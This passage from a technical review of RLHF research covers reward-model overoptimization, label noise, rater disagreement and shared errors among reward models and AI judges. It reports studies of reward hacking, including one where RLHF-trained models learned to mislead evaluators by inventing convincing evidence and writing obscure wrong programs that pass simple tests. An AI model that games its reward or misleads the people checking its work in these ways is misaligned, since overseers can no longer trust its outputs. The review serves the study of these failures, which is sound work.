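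The smallest model (1 billion parameters) overoptimized almost immediately, while the largest (6.9 billion) was less prone to it. This is consistent with Gao's finding that policy size hardly matters, because in direct alignment the same network acts as both the policy and an implicit reward model, so making it larger also improves the proxy.

People labelled the training comparisons behind these curves, so the curves can't show what happens when labels don't conflict. In a toy experiment in the same paper, Rafailov and colleagues trained a small network on a single preference between two sequences of actions, so there were no conflicting labels. All three algorithms still shifted substantial probability onto sequences that appeared nowhere in the data. The training objective only compares the preferred sequence with the rejected one. Both can lose probability as long as the rejected one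 loses more, and the lost probability moves to other sequences because the total must equal one.

Contradictory labels make the objective constrain the model even less. Suppose two answers start out equally likely and each is preferred to the other once, while a third answer doesn't appear in the data. The model then scores equally well on the objective whether it gives the first two answers 50 per cent probability each, or gives them 1 per cent each and the third 98 per cent.

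### Retraining the reward model

Developers often respond to overoptimization by collecting new comparisons on the optimized model's answers, retraining the reward model and optimizing again. Gao's formula suggests that this should work very well. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, and each follows the same curve, the total gold reward is

R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

The peak is then k times as far away and k times as high. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, four rounds would raise its height from 1.79 to 7.17. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that distances add up. Gao and colleagues say it must break down once the rounds become short enough.

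*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reported much more modest gains. In each of four rounds, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled answers to 1,000 instructions, and 70-million-parameter proxies trained a 410-million-parameter policy. After one round, gold reward collapsed beyond a divergence of about 200 and dropped below its starting level. The best method pooled the comparisons from all rounds and restarted from the original policy each time. It kept gold reward positive even at high divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed from round to round. But most methods gained little after the third round, and all of them still showed some overoptimization after the fourth.

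Results were worse when each round continued from the previous round's policy, which is closer to what the formula assumes. The policy overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold reward never rose above zero in the third or fourth. This suggests that developers should catch overoptimization early, since a better reward model may not repair a policy that has already overoptimized. The experiment isn't a clean test of the formula, though, because every round ran for 6,000 steps even if gold reward had already peaked.

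Even when raters agree perfectly, the cost and delay of checking answers could still matter, because each round of retraining the reward model needs labels on new answers. If a label takes a month to arrive, four rounds take at least four months, and a developer may be tempted to keep optimizing against an old reward model in the meantime.

### A 2026 version with larger models

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, brought the design up to date for creative writing. Their gold judge was a model of 32 billion parameters that they had fine-tuned on story pairs ranked by Reddit votes. It labelled pairs of human-written stories, and proxy judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters learned from its labels. Some of these judges gave a verdict immediately, and others wrote out their reasoning first. During training, a judge compared two new stories from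 the current policy, and DPO updated the policy to favour the winner. (One frozen judge labelled everything, but the labels may not be as consistent as Gao's. A judge that only compares pairs could prefer story A to B, B to C and C to A.)

Overoptimization appeared here too. In a run where both the policy and a reasoning judge had 4 billion parameters, the judge's rating of the policy rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between steps 320 and 460, while the gold rating fell from 803 to 502. These are Elo ratings, so the drop in the gold rating means the later policy would win about 15 per cent of comparisons with the earlier one. The curve comes from a single run and is noisy. Ten steps before the end, the gold rating was still 577.

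Policy size seemed to matter more than it had in Gao's experiments. With a 4B-parameter reasoning judge, gold ratings peaked around step 130 for an 8B policy and around step 320 for a 4B policy. Smaller policies peaked near the end of the run. Raychev and colleagues suggest that larger policies may find a judge's weaknesses sooner. But they counted training steps, whereas Gao compared peaks by KL divergence, so both results could be right.

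### Held-out accuracy as a forecast

Before optimization starts, developers can measure how well a reward model predicts labels it hasn't seen. This measures the reward model more directly than rater agreement does. Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with the same loss on unseen labels would withstand optimization equally well, whatever their size and training data, and found weak evidence for this.

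Later results give weaker support for using accuracy to predict performance. For models of the same size, Rafailov and colleagues found no clear relation between how accurately a model's implicit reward ranked pairs of answers and how well the model performed. In the creative writing experiments, the reasoning judges were more accurate than the direct ones at every size. Yet policies trained with the direct judges reached a higher peak gold rating in seven of eight matched comparisons, and the difference was statistically clear in five of those. A reasoning judge taken from partway through training, with an accuracy of 79.2 per cent, also produced a better policy than a later version with 82.3 per cent. The direct and reasoning judges were trained by different methods, so reasoning itself may not explain the difference between their policies.

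A judge's accuracy on answers collected before training doesn't determine its accuracy on those the policy writes during training. Raychev and colleagues measured accuracy on human-written stories, but training relied on verdicts about the policy's own stories. Two judges with the same error rate can also train a policy toward different behavior if they err on different pairs. Rater agreement has both weaknesses if developers measure it only once, before training. Still, larger judges generally trained better policies, so some properties of a reward model that developers know in advance do help predict the outcome.

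### What a gold model can't show

A gold model is only a stand-in for what people want. On the riddle about holes and water, the best of 30,000 answers described how potholes let water in and damage vehicles. Its gold score was 0.55, compared with 0.48 for "A sponge", so by the experiment's own measure, optimization had found a better answer.

In the creative writing experiments, when a direct judge of 4 billion parameters trained a policy of the same size, 94 per cent of the stories at the peak gold rating began with the same line. Readers would probably count that as a failure, despite the high rating. When Raychev and colleagues had a different model compare 80 pairs of stories, the policies trained by direct judges won only 42, so their advantage in gold rating may partly reflect the gold judge's biases. Experiments of this kind measure the gap between the proxy and the labels, but not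 any gap between the labels and human intent.

The proxy and gold models may also make the same mistakes. Gao's reward models were all built on GPT-3, and all the judges in the creative writing experiments, including the gold one, were Qwen3 models. If both models overrate the same bad answer, both scores rise and the experiment records an improvement. Synthetic experiments therefore probably understate how much overoptimization the same proxies would cause if people judged the answers.

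These studies also provide little evidence about differences between tasks. Gao and colleagues averaged over a broad mixture of instructions, though they saw similar-looking curves in a separate question-answering setting. The later studies used different models, training methods and gold rewards along with different tasks, so comparing their peaks wouldn't isolate the effect of the task. None of the studies held the reward model and the number of comparisons fixed while varying how checkable the task was.

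## Reward-model experiments with added label noise

Researchers can control rater agreement in the synthetic experiment by flipping some of the labels. The task, the prompts and the gold model stay the same, so any consistent difference between clean and noisy runs comes from the disagreement. Flipped labels reduced the gains from optimization and worsened overoptimization. In one case, an ensemble that had been stable with clean labels began to overoptimize.

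### How flips translate into agreement

Suppose each rater independently gives the wrong label with probability e. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability (1 − e)² + e². If each of the two answers is equally likely to be the better one, Cohen's kappa is (1 − 2e)².

Kappa also gives a rough estimate of how many more votes are needed to offset the noise. If many raters compare two answers of nearly equal quality, flips shrink the better answer's lead in votes by a factor of 1 − 2e, while the sampling error stays about the same. Establishing the lead with the same confidence then takes 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many votes, and this multiplier equals 1/kappa.

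| Labels flipped | Raw agreement | Kappa | Labels needed, relative to no flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82% | 0.64 | 1.6 times |
| 25% | 62.5% | 0.25 | 4 times |
| 35% | 54.5% | 0.09 | 11 times |
| 45% | 50.5% | 0.01 | 100 times |

### Single reward models and ensembles

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) recreated Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiment with open models, and ran it both with exact labels and with 25 per cent of the labels flipped. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy 1.4 billion and the main proxies 44 million. They flipped labels to imitate human annotators, who they say agree 60 to 75 per cent of the time. If annotators err independently, those rates imply that 15 to 28 per cent of labels are wrong, so 25 per cent is near the top of that range. They also tested 35 per cent, which is above it.

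They compared single reward models with ensembles of five. All five trained on the same labels and differed only in their random seeds, which set the starting weights of the scoring layer and the order of the data. There were three ways to combine the five scores:

- **Mean:** take the average.
- **Worst case:** take the lowest score.
- **Uncertainty-weighted:** take the average and subtract a multiple of the variance among the scores.

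Suppose four models give an answer 2 points and the fifth gives it 6, while all five give a second answer 2.5. The first answer has the higher mean (2.8 against 2.5), but the second has the higher worst-case score (2.5 against 2). The second also has the higher uncertainty-weighted score (2.5 against 1.52) if that score is the mean minus 0.5 times the variance. The worst-case and uncertainty-weighted methods are called conservative because one model's overestimate can't make an answer win.

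In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 draws, the results were:

| Proxy reward | Exact labels | 25% flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | Some models overoptimized | Overoptimized |
| Mean of five | Stable | Overoptimized |
| Worst case or uncertainty-weighted | Stable | Stable |

The ensembles improved final gold reward over single models by up to about 30 per cent with exact labels and 75 per cent with noisy ones. The larger figure is probably due in large part to a weaker baseline. When Coste and colleagues compared gold scores prompt by prompt, the uncertainty-weighted ensemble beat the single models 57.2 per cent of the time with exact labels and 58.2 per cent with noisy ones.

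Noise also changed how strong a KL penalty reinforcement learning needed. Every method did best with a penalty weight of 0.01 when the labels were exact. With noisy labels, the mean ensemble did best at 0.1, while 0.01 still kept the conservative ensembles from overoptimizing. A single model needed 0.2 to avoid overoptimizing, which considerably reduced its performance. The ensembles kept their advantage when 35 per cent of labels were wrong.

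The mean probably failed partly because noise made the five models' scores differ much more from the start, which gave the policy more individual overestimates to exploit. Averaging also can't remove mistakes that all five models learned from the same flipped labels.

Coste and colleagues used noisy labels in some runs because overoptimization was hard to see without them. The mean ensemble with exact labels might also have peaked eventually, with more draws than they could run. Their result is therefore good evidence that noise makes the peak come earlier, but weaker evidence that noise causes a peak that would not otherwise occur.

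*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) had earlier pointed to the same link. It trained models on labels from three sources: human annotators, a pool of 13 simulated annotators with 25 per cent of their labels flipped, and a single GPT-4 prompt. Models overoptimized when trained on the first two sources but not the third. GPT-4 matched the human majority about as often as another human did (65 against 66 per cent), but its own repeated labels were much more consistent. The three sources also differed in their preferences, so this comparison doesn't isolate noise. A separate test did isolate it, and overoptimization seemed to occur with label flips alone, though it was strongest when the flips were combined with the 13 different annotators.

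Consistency alone did not produce the best model, however. When people compared each model's outputs with those of a fixed reference model, the policy trained on human labels won 55 per cent of the time, the one trained on GPT-4's labels 50 per cent, and the one trained on the noisy pool 43 per cent. The starting model won 44 per cent.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, repeated the best-of-n experiment with 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons and four random seeds per condition. Overoptimization sometimes appeared with exact labels, but it was more pronounced with 25 per cent of labels flipped and with fewer comparisons. In some runs gold reward fell from the start, and in some runs with noisy labels it fell or stayed flat before rising at high numbers of draws.

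### What flips do to a reward model

Randomly flipping labels at a rate e below one half doesn't change which answer they favour on average. If raters would prefer answer A with probability p, the labels after flipping favour it with probability e + (1 − 2e)p. This rises with p and equals one half when p does, so with unlimited data a reward model would rank any two answers as before, but with less confidence. At a flip rate of 25 per cent, an answer that raters would always prefer is labelled as the preferred one 75 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a score difference of 1.1 points.

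In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) added label noise to four public preference datasets and trained reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters on them. With 30 per cent of labels flipped, the models kept between 79 and 95 per cent of their best accuracy on held-out pairs. Their predicted probabilities moved toward 0.5 instead of reversing.

With limited data, flipping labels also does damage that barely shows in accuracy. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained two kinds of reward model on 160,800 human comparisons and flipped up to half the labels. Flipping 10 per cent lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The average score gap between preferred and rejected answers halved at a flip rate of 16 per cent for the smaller model and 33 per cent for the larger. A smaller gap does not in itself affect best-of-n, which depends only on the order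 of the scores. Wu also ran best-of-n with up to 64 draws, using the reward model trained on unflipped labels as the gold model. The gain in gold reward shrank as the flip rate increased and disappeared at 50 per cent, yet every proxy's own score kept rising. Because gold reward was flat at 50 per cent, this was a failure to improve and not yet overoptimization, although gold reward might have fallen after 64 draws.

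The swapped labels also made the reward model rely more on length. The correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with no swaps to 0.29 with 30 per cent of labels swapped. Random label errors had contributed to a systematic error, a preference for long answers. A policy can exploit that preference, so random disagreement could plausibly lead to overoptimization this way. The agreement rate doesn't show which feature the model will come to rely on, or how easily a policy could exploit it.

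### How far more data can compensate

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias asked how much gold reward a policy can gain from M comparisons. In their model, the gold rewards of possible responses are independent and normal, with standard deviation σ. Each response has probability p of being a suitable answer to a given prompt. The policy may move a KL divergence of K away from a base policy that chooses without any information about rewards. They prove that its average gain over the base policy is at most

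σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

This upper bound is the same with and without noise, because neither half of the proof requires accurate labels. The first half shows that a policy within K of one that ignores rewards can gain at most σ√(2K), whatever information it uses. In the second half, M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit a given prompt, and the labels contain no information about any others. Noisy labels can't provide more information than the exact gold rewards of the compared responses. Even a policy given those exact rewards could do no better than choose the best response, which gains at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)) on average.

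Noise affects how close a policy can get to this ceiling. To show that a policy can get close, Aouad and colleagues select about √(2M) responses and compare every pair once. Exact labels then reveal the full ranking. With noisy labels, they rank each response by the share of its comparisons that it wins. The number of comparisons per response grows with M, so the errors average out and the top-ranked response is nearly the best. If p√(2M) is at least 4, this construction gives a gain of at least

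c × σ√(min{K, log(p√(2M))}).

The value of c is fixed when labels are exact and depends only on β/σ when they are noisy. Here β is the scale of the noise, and raters prefer the better of two responses with probability 1/(1 + e^(−gap/β)). Noise therefore changes the height of the guaranteed curve but not its shape.

Even a small drop in the gain could take many more comparisons to offset, because √log M grows very slowly with the number of comparisons, M. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only 40 per cent. If noise lowered the gain by 10 per cent, a developer with 10,000 comparisons would need about 87,000 in total to make up for it.

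The theorem also doesn't show that noise averages out at realistic sizes. When β equals σ, about 27 per cent of labels are wrong, and the proof's upper bound on the reward lost to noise stays above one σ until M reaches roughly 10⁷⁰. The true loss is probably far smaller, but experiments would have to show this. The theorem doesn't predict when gold reward will fall, either. Its proxy is the best possible estimate of gold reward given the labels, so a gain in proxy reward brings an equal gain in gold reward on average, and overoptimization can't occur.

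A 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts. Proxy models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters were trained on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons. In the noisy runs, which used only the two smaller proxies, 33.6 per cent of labels differed from the exact ones. Aouad and colleagues optimized against each proxy both by best-of-n and by reweighting 8,192 sampled responses to give more weight to those with high proxy scores. They found the highest gold reward that each proxy reached on 128 new prompts and fitted the formula a + b√log M to these peaks. The table gives R², the share of variation in the peaks that the formula explains.

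| Proxy | Labels | R², best-of-n | R², reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Exact | 0.992 | 0.991 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | 0.951 | 0.947 |
| 1.7B | Exact | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| 1.7B | Noisy | 0.963 | 0.953 |
| 4B | Exact | 0.972 | 0.970 |

The formula fits well in every condition, and far better than growth in proportion to M or √M. Plain log M fits almost as well, and slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels (0.954 against 0.949), so the noisy runs don't determine the exact form. Aouad and colleagues suggest that the noisy fits are looser because the errors need more comparisons to average out.

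These figures show that noise preserved the shape of the curve, but they don't show how much it lowered the peaks, because each condition has its own a and b. The number of prompts grew from 2 to 1,000 along with the number of comparisons, so some of the improvement may come from variety. Neither method trains a policy, so the proxies only had to score responses that the starting model already gives. A trained policy can produce unfamiliar responses, where more data of the same kind may help less.

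### Training on noisy preferences

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, trained policies with DPO. A gold model with 11 billion parameters labelled pairs of answers from a 770-million-parameter model, for assistant dialogue and for summarizing Reddit posts. They made between 5 and 50 per cent of the labels wrong, then measured how often the gold model preferred the trained policy to the starting policy.

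Below a noise rate of 30 per cent, another 10 percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40 per cent, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. This may be because, by the kappa calculation, raising noise from 20 to 30 per cent roughly doubles the number of labels needed, while raising it from 40 to 45 per cent quadruples it. At 45 per cent noise, the trained policy still beat the starting model more than half the time.

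At 50 per cent label noise, the labels contained no information and training made the model worse. Noise in the reward can therefore harm training even when it doesn't favour any particular mistake. This may be because contradictory labels make it easier for DPO to shift probability to answers outside the data.

In their DPO experiments, Gao, Alon and Metzler also varied which labels were wrong. One version flipped all pairs with equal probability, and two others flipped close pairs more often. At the same noise rate, all three did similar harm, which is encouraging for an index that measures only how often raters disagree. Wu's results seem to conflict with this, because reversing the closest 30 per cent of pairs nearly destroyed the reward signal, while reversing the clearest 30 per cent left it largely intact. But Wu reversed every label in the chosen group, which is a systematic error.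 The DPO experiments flipped even the closest pairs at most half the time, so the labels never favoured the worse answer on average.

Stronger KL penalties didn't repair the damage and sometimes increased it. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) identifies two types of reward hacking that come from chance fluctuations in preference data, and finds that many existing methods are vulnerable to both even when the policy stays close to its starting point.

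Discarding uncertain pairs helped when label errors were concentrated among close pairs, even though the most effective filters removed over half the data. It didn't help when every pair's label was equally likely to be flipped. However, Gao, Alon and Metzler judged uncertainty with the gold model, which a developer wouldn't have. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) instead modifies DPO to model each pair's flip probability using features of the comparison.

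### Forecasting from an agreement rate

If disagreement among real raters were random, their rate of agreement would be a useful guide to how much data a task needs. With the kappa of 0.42 estimated earlier for GDPval's experts, it would take about 24,000 comparisons to match 10,000 error-free ones. At $86 per review, the extra 14,000 would cost $1.2 million.

If every task has the same number of comparisons, tasks with lower agreement should also improve less and peak earlier. The evidence for smaller gains is fairly strong, but the evidence for an earlier peak comes mainly from best-of-n experiments with small proxies. The DPO study measured only final win rates, so it can't show when gold reward peaked.

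Coste and colleagues' runs are further evidence that an agreement rate can't predict where gold reward peaks. Their five single reward models learned from the same noise-free labels, yet only some overoptimized, and the model with the worst validation loss was among those that didn't. With noisy labels, using the lowest of five scores instead of their mean removed the fall in gold reward, even though the agreement rate stayed the same. None of these experiments varied the noise rate across tasks and checked whether the tasks failed in the predicted order.

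The forecast also depends on why raters disagree. If every rater makes random mistakes on a quarter of pairs, two raters agree 62.5 per cent of the time. If a quarter of raters consistently hold the opposite preference and the rest never make mistakes, two randomly chosen raters also agree 62.5 per cent of the time. Asking the same rater again can correct an error in the first case, but produces the same answer in the second.

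## Real disagreement, and raters who agree on the same mistake

Random label flips simulate careless errors, but people also disagree because they have different tastes or read the task differently. Collecting more votes can't resolve these differences, and a reward model that has to give one score ends up favoring one view. Raters can also agree on a wrong verdict, and a high agreement rate then hides errors that a model could learn to exploit.

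### What people disagree about

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two public datasets in which several annotators judged each pair of responses. Annotators disagreed about which response was better on 39 per cent of pairs in MultiPref, which has 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and on 24 per cent in HelpSteer2, which has 12,000 pairs with three to five annotators each. Neither figure counts pairs that drew only ties or slight preferences. Agreement, measured by a version of kappa that gives large disagreements more weight, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

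Three of the researchers read samples of the contested pairs and marked every cause that seemed to apply, so the shares add up to more than 100 per cent. These were the most common causes:

| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
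| Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |
| Refusing on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |

One unclear request was for the model to pretend to be a database server. In one response the model described itself in that role, and in the other it displayed a command prompt and waited.

Carelessness may cause more of the disagreement than the table suggests, because the researchers inferred the causes from the responses. If an annotator clicked the wrong button on a pair that differed in length, the pair would still look like a dispute about length. Asking the same annotator again would help distinguish mistakes from real disagreement.

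Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many labels may not reflect a stable preference. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions on which they have no opinion. When Ghafouri and colleagues dropped the least consistent annotators, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6 per cent of prompts. Dropping annotators at random would also flip some close votes, but the inconsistency leaned in a particular direction, so it wasn't random noise.

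Asking an annotator the same question twice doesn't reveal whether annotators interpret the instructions differently. One may always take "helpful" to mean informative, while another always takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both are consistent, but they will keep disagreeing until someone rewrites the instructions.

A forced choice can create disagreement between people who would accept both answers. Asked when Malaysia became independent, one person might say 1957, when Malaya did, and another 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), Malaysian participants accepted or rejected each of three responses separately, with three participants per prompt. At least two responses won a majority on 79 per cent of 107 prompts, but chance alone could explain that figure. Participants accepted 65 per cent of all responses,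 and accepting at random at that rate would give two or more majority winners on about 80 per cent of prompts. The participants' written reasons are better evidence that they saw merit in several answers.

### What a reward model learns from divided raters

*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a taxonomy of annotator disagreement, separates random from systematic variation because a model can learn only the systematic kind. A standard reward model, however, can't represent systematic variation. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the labels but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the rater is or which instructions they followed.

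Their example is a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose the information is worth 10 points to the 20 per cent of users with low incomes and −1 point to everyone else. Its average value is then 1.2 points (0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1). But 80 per cent of comparisons favour the answer that leaves it out, so the reward model scores the answer that includes it 1.4 points lower. The comparisons show which answer each rater preferred, but not how much it mattered to them.

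Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, standard training ranks answers by their Borda count, the average share of comparisons that an answer wins against the others. If hidden context adds the same kind of independent random error to every answer, this ranking matches the ranking by average value. Random flips simulate this benign case. In other cases the two rankings can differ, and no method can always recover the average value from comparisons alone.

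Optimization then turns a split among raters into a policy that almost always gives the answer the majority prefers. If 60 per cent of raters prefer the longer of two answers, the reward model scores it 0.41 points higher. If a policy starts out giving each answer half the time and trains with a KL penalty weight of 0.1, its penalized reward is highest when it gives the longer answer 98 per cent of the time.

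The reward models that Zhang and colleagues tested scored two responses nearly as far apart when annotators strongly disagreed about which was better as when they agreed. One model, trained on HelpSteer2's combined scores, put the responses 1.57 points apart on average when annotators agreed, 1.34 when they had strong preferences in opposite directions, and 0.86 when most of them called the pair a tie. A language model acting as judge picked a winner in 74 per cent of MultiPref's contested pairs and 73 per cent of the pairs on which annotators agreed. A developer who sees only these scores can't tell which pairs divided the raters.

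### Evaluators who accept the same wrong answers

Training can also produce wrong answers that most raters accept. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this in two tasks with known answers. In the first, a 7-billion-parameter model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the second, a model of the same size wrote programs for problems that had 34 tests each on average.

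For the questions, the reward model was trained on either people's judgements of such arguments or data from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots. For the programs, the reward was passing the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had relied on about two simple tests of their own. The researchers hired 35 experienced readers and 10 engineering students to judge outputs from before and after training, without telling them which were which. The judges had three minutes per argument or ten per program, and earned more for correct verdicts.

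| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judged arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so lack of effort doesn't explain their errors. When Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness instead, correctness rose and the models misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause.

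The trained models invented more convincing evidence and kept their arguments consistent. Their wrong programs were harder to read, so the students relied on their own tests, which the programs passed. The experiment's design partly explains the programming result, because training rewarded programs for passing simple tests and the students then used simple tests. The result with Chatbot Arena is more worrying, since that reward came from ordinary preference data and nobody had designed it around these evaluators.

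The evaluators' verdicts on programs correlated at 0.63 with one another, but at only 0.49 with whether the programs were correct. If the evaluators had erred independently, their verdicts would have correlated with one another at about 0.24 (0.49²), so they must have shared many mistakes. A developer who applied the regressional formula to the 0.63 correlation would expect about 63 per cent of an apparent gain to be real. In the experiment, approval of programs rose by 14.3 points, but correctness barely improved.

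Agreement between raters can rise even as validity falls. Suppose two raters judge 50 right and 50 wrong answers. Each accepts 90 per cent of the right ones and 20 per cent of the wrong ones, and their errors are independent. The model then learns to put an invented statistic into 30 of its wrong answers, and both raters accept all 30. They accept the other answers at the same rates as before.

| | Before | After |
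|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 75% | 85% |
| Kappa | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 20% | 68% |
| Youden's J | 0.70 | 0.22 |

If the raters' errors were independent, a J of 0.22 would give a kappa of only 0.07. The gap between 0.07 and 0.54 would reveal the shared bias, but a developer can only estimate J by checking some answers with a method that doesn't have the same weakness. More raters wouldn't help if they all trusted invented statistics.

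### Reward models and judges that err together

Developers often replace human raters with several models, hoping that the models' errors will cancel out. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Helping or Herding?* with reward models for two kinds of summarization and for assistant dialogue. For each task and model size, they ran pretraining five times with different random seeds and fine-tuned each result five times, which gave 25 reward models with almost the same accuracy on ordinary pairs of answers. Yet on dialogue and one of the summarization tasks, two models from different pretraining runs picked different best answers from the same 16 more than half the time. On that summarization task, such models also disagreed more as reinforcement learning went on.

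This diversity improved the results of best-of-n sampling on Reddit summaries. With a single reward model, the selected outputs beat the starting model's outputs 85.3 per cent of the time. This rose to 87.3 per cent with an ensemble whose members shared a pretraining run, and to 90 per cent with an ensemble whose members each had a separate pretraining run.

But the members of an ensemble could still all share a weakness. After reinforcement learning for helpfulness, about half of the assistant's answers contained lists, compared with roughly 8 per cent of responses in the preference data. Reddit summaries doubled in length, although the summaries people preferred were only slightly longer than the ones they rejected. On the other summarization task, training for factual accuracy produced short summaries with fewer numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moves answers far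 from the labelled data, where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way. Their conclusions are more pessimistic than those of Coste and colleagues, who used synthetic labels.

Judges from different companies also share errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, on 1,000 items that 100 people each had already labelled. The number of effective votes among k judges is

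k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Kohli measured φ at 0.39, so nine judges are worth about 2.2 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be worth only 2.6. The panel was right 72.0 per cent of the time and its best member 71.8 per cent. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more correlated.

By the same measure, panels of people were worth four to six votes, but that comparison favors people because the correct label was whatever most of the 100 annotators chose. A mistake that most people make therefore didn't count as an error.

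Newer models are more accurate than the older of Kohli's judges, such as GPT-4o, but their remaining errors overlap more. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of responses. Each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three were worth 1.4 independent votes. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, a majority vote was right 68 per cent of the time, while the judges individually averaged 71 per cent.

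Adding weaker models can make a panel more independent without making it more accurate. A mixed panel of 11 strong and weak judges had 3.8 effective votes on the first dataset, but its majority was right 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 93.3 per cent for the three strong judges. Effective votes measure how much of the judges' information is redundant, but a panel's accuracy also depends on how often each judge is right.

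### Disagreement as a warning signal

Disagreement still carries information about individual answers. Kohli's nine judges were right 90.9 per cent of the time when they were unanimous, but the majority was right only 63.1 per cent of the time when any judge dissented. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of verifier errors, cites a similar finding that answers on which verifiers disagreed were mostly wrong.

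Disagreement can also help researchers find a judge's biases. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model to predict how widely people's scores would vary, then used it to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark that uses a model as the judge. When they read these prompts, they found 21 where some models had complied and others had refused, and the judge preferred the compliant response every time. A policy could exploit such a bias during training.

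Several methods go further and lower the reward wherever scores vary. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a reward model that outputs a range of possible scores for each answer. They combined data from raters who judged helpfulness with data from raters who judged harmlessness, without labelling which was which. They then tested it on jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get around a model's safety training. Using its average score, one version rated the harmful response higher on 32.1 per cent of these prompts. Scoring each answer near the bottom of its range cut this to 13.4 per cent and left accuracy on helpfulness unchanged at 66.2 per cent. A standard reward model rated the harmful response higher on 25.1 per cent of the prompts. These tests compared prepared responses, so they don't show what a policy would learn from the cautious scores.

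The same method gives a possible verifiability index, the share of variation in scores that the answers explain. It was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined. A second version of the model gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41 for the same data, so values are comparable only within one version. The index also can't distinguish differences in taste from careless rating, since both leave variation that the answers don't explain.

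The method in Singha's *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) lowers an action's value during training when the learner's own estimates disagree or when annotators do. It reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6 per cent in tests on grid worlds and simulated robots, with three simulated annotators. Singha assumes that the reward's error stays below a limit that rises with disagreement. Shared mistakes violate that assumption, because raters can agree completely on a reward that is far too high.

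The evidence for the penalty is weaker on real preference data. Eisenstein and colleagues subtracted the standard deviation of an ensemble's scores from the mean score, and this usually worked no better than using the mean alone. If all five models in an ensemble overrate answers full of lists by two points, the mean rises by two points but the standard deviation stays the same, so the penalty doesn't correct the error.

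A penalty can also suppress answers that deserve their reward. In the Pell Grant example, the information is worth 1.2 points on average, with a standard deviation of 4.4. Subtracting one standard deviation gives −3.2, so a chatbot using this penalty would leave the information out even if its reward model predicted every user's gain or loss exactly. The method doesn't distinguish a harmful response that some raters find useful from a valuable one that most raters find irrelevant.

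### Where agreement helps and where it misleads

If raters independently accept a wrong answer with probability f, two of them agree with probability f² + (1 − f)², the same formula as for flipped labels. This probability is 1 when no raters accept the answer, falls to one half when half of them do, and returns to 1 when they all do. Low agreement can therefore reveal a weakness that only some raters have, but when all raters share a weakness, they agree as much as they would on an easy task.

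The rates that Wen and colleagues measured fall on both sides of the low point. By this formula, agreement during training would have dropped from 58 to 50 per cent on wrong programs, and risen from 50 to 58 per cent on wrong answers to the questions when the Chatbot Arena reward was used. Evaluators got worse in both cases, so a change in agreement isn't enough to tell whether they are becoming more or less reliable.

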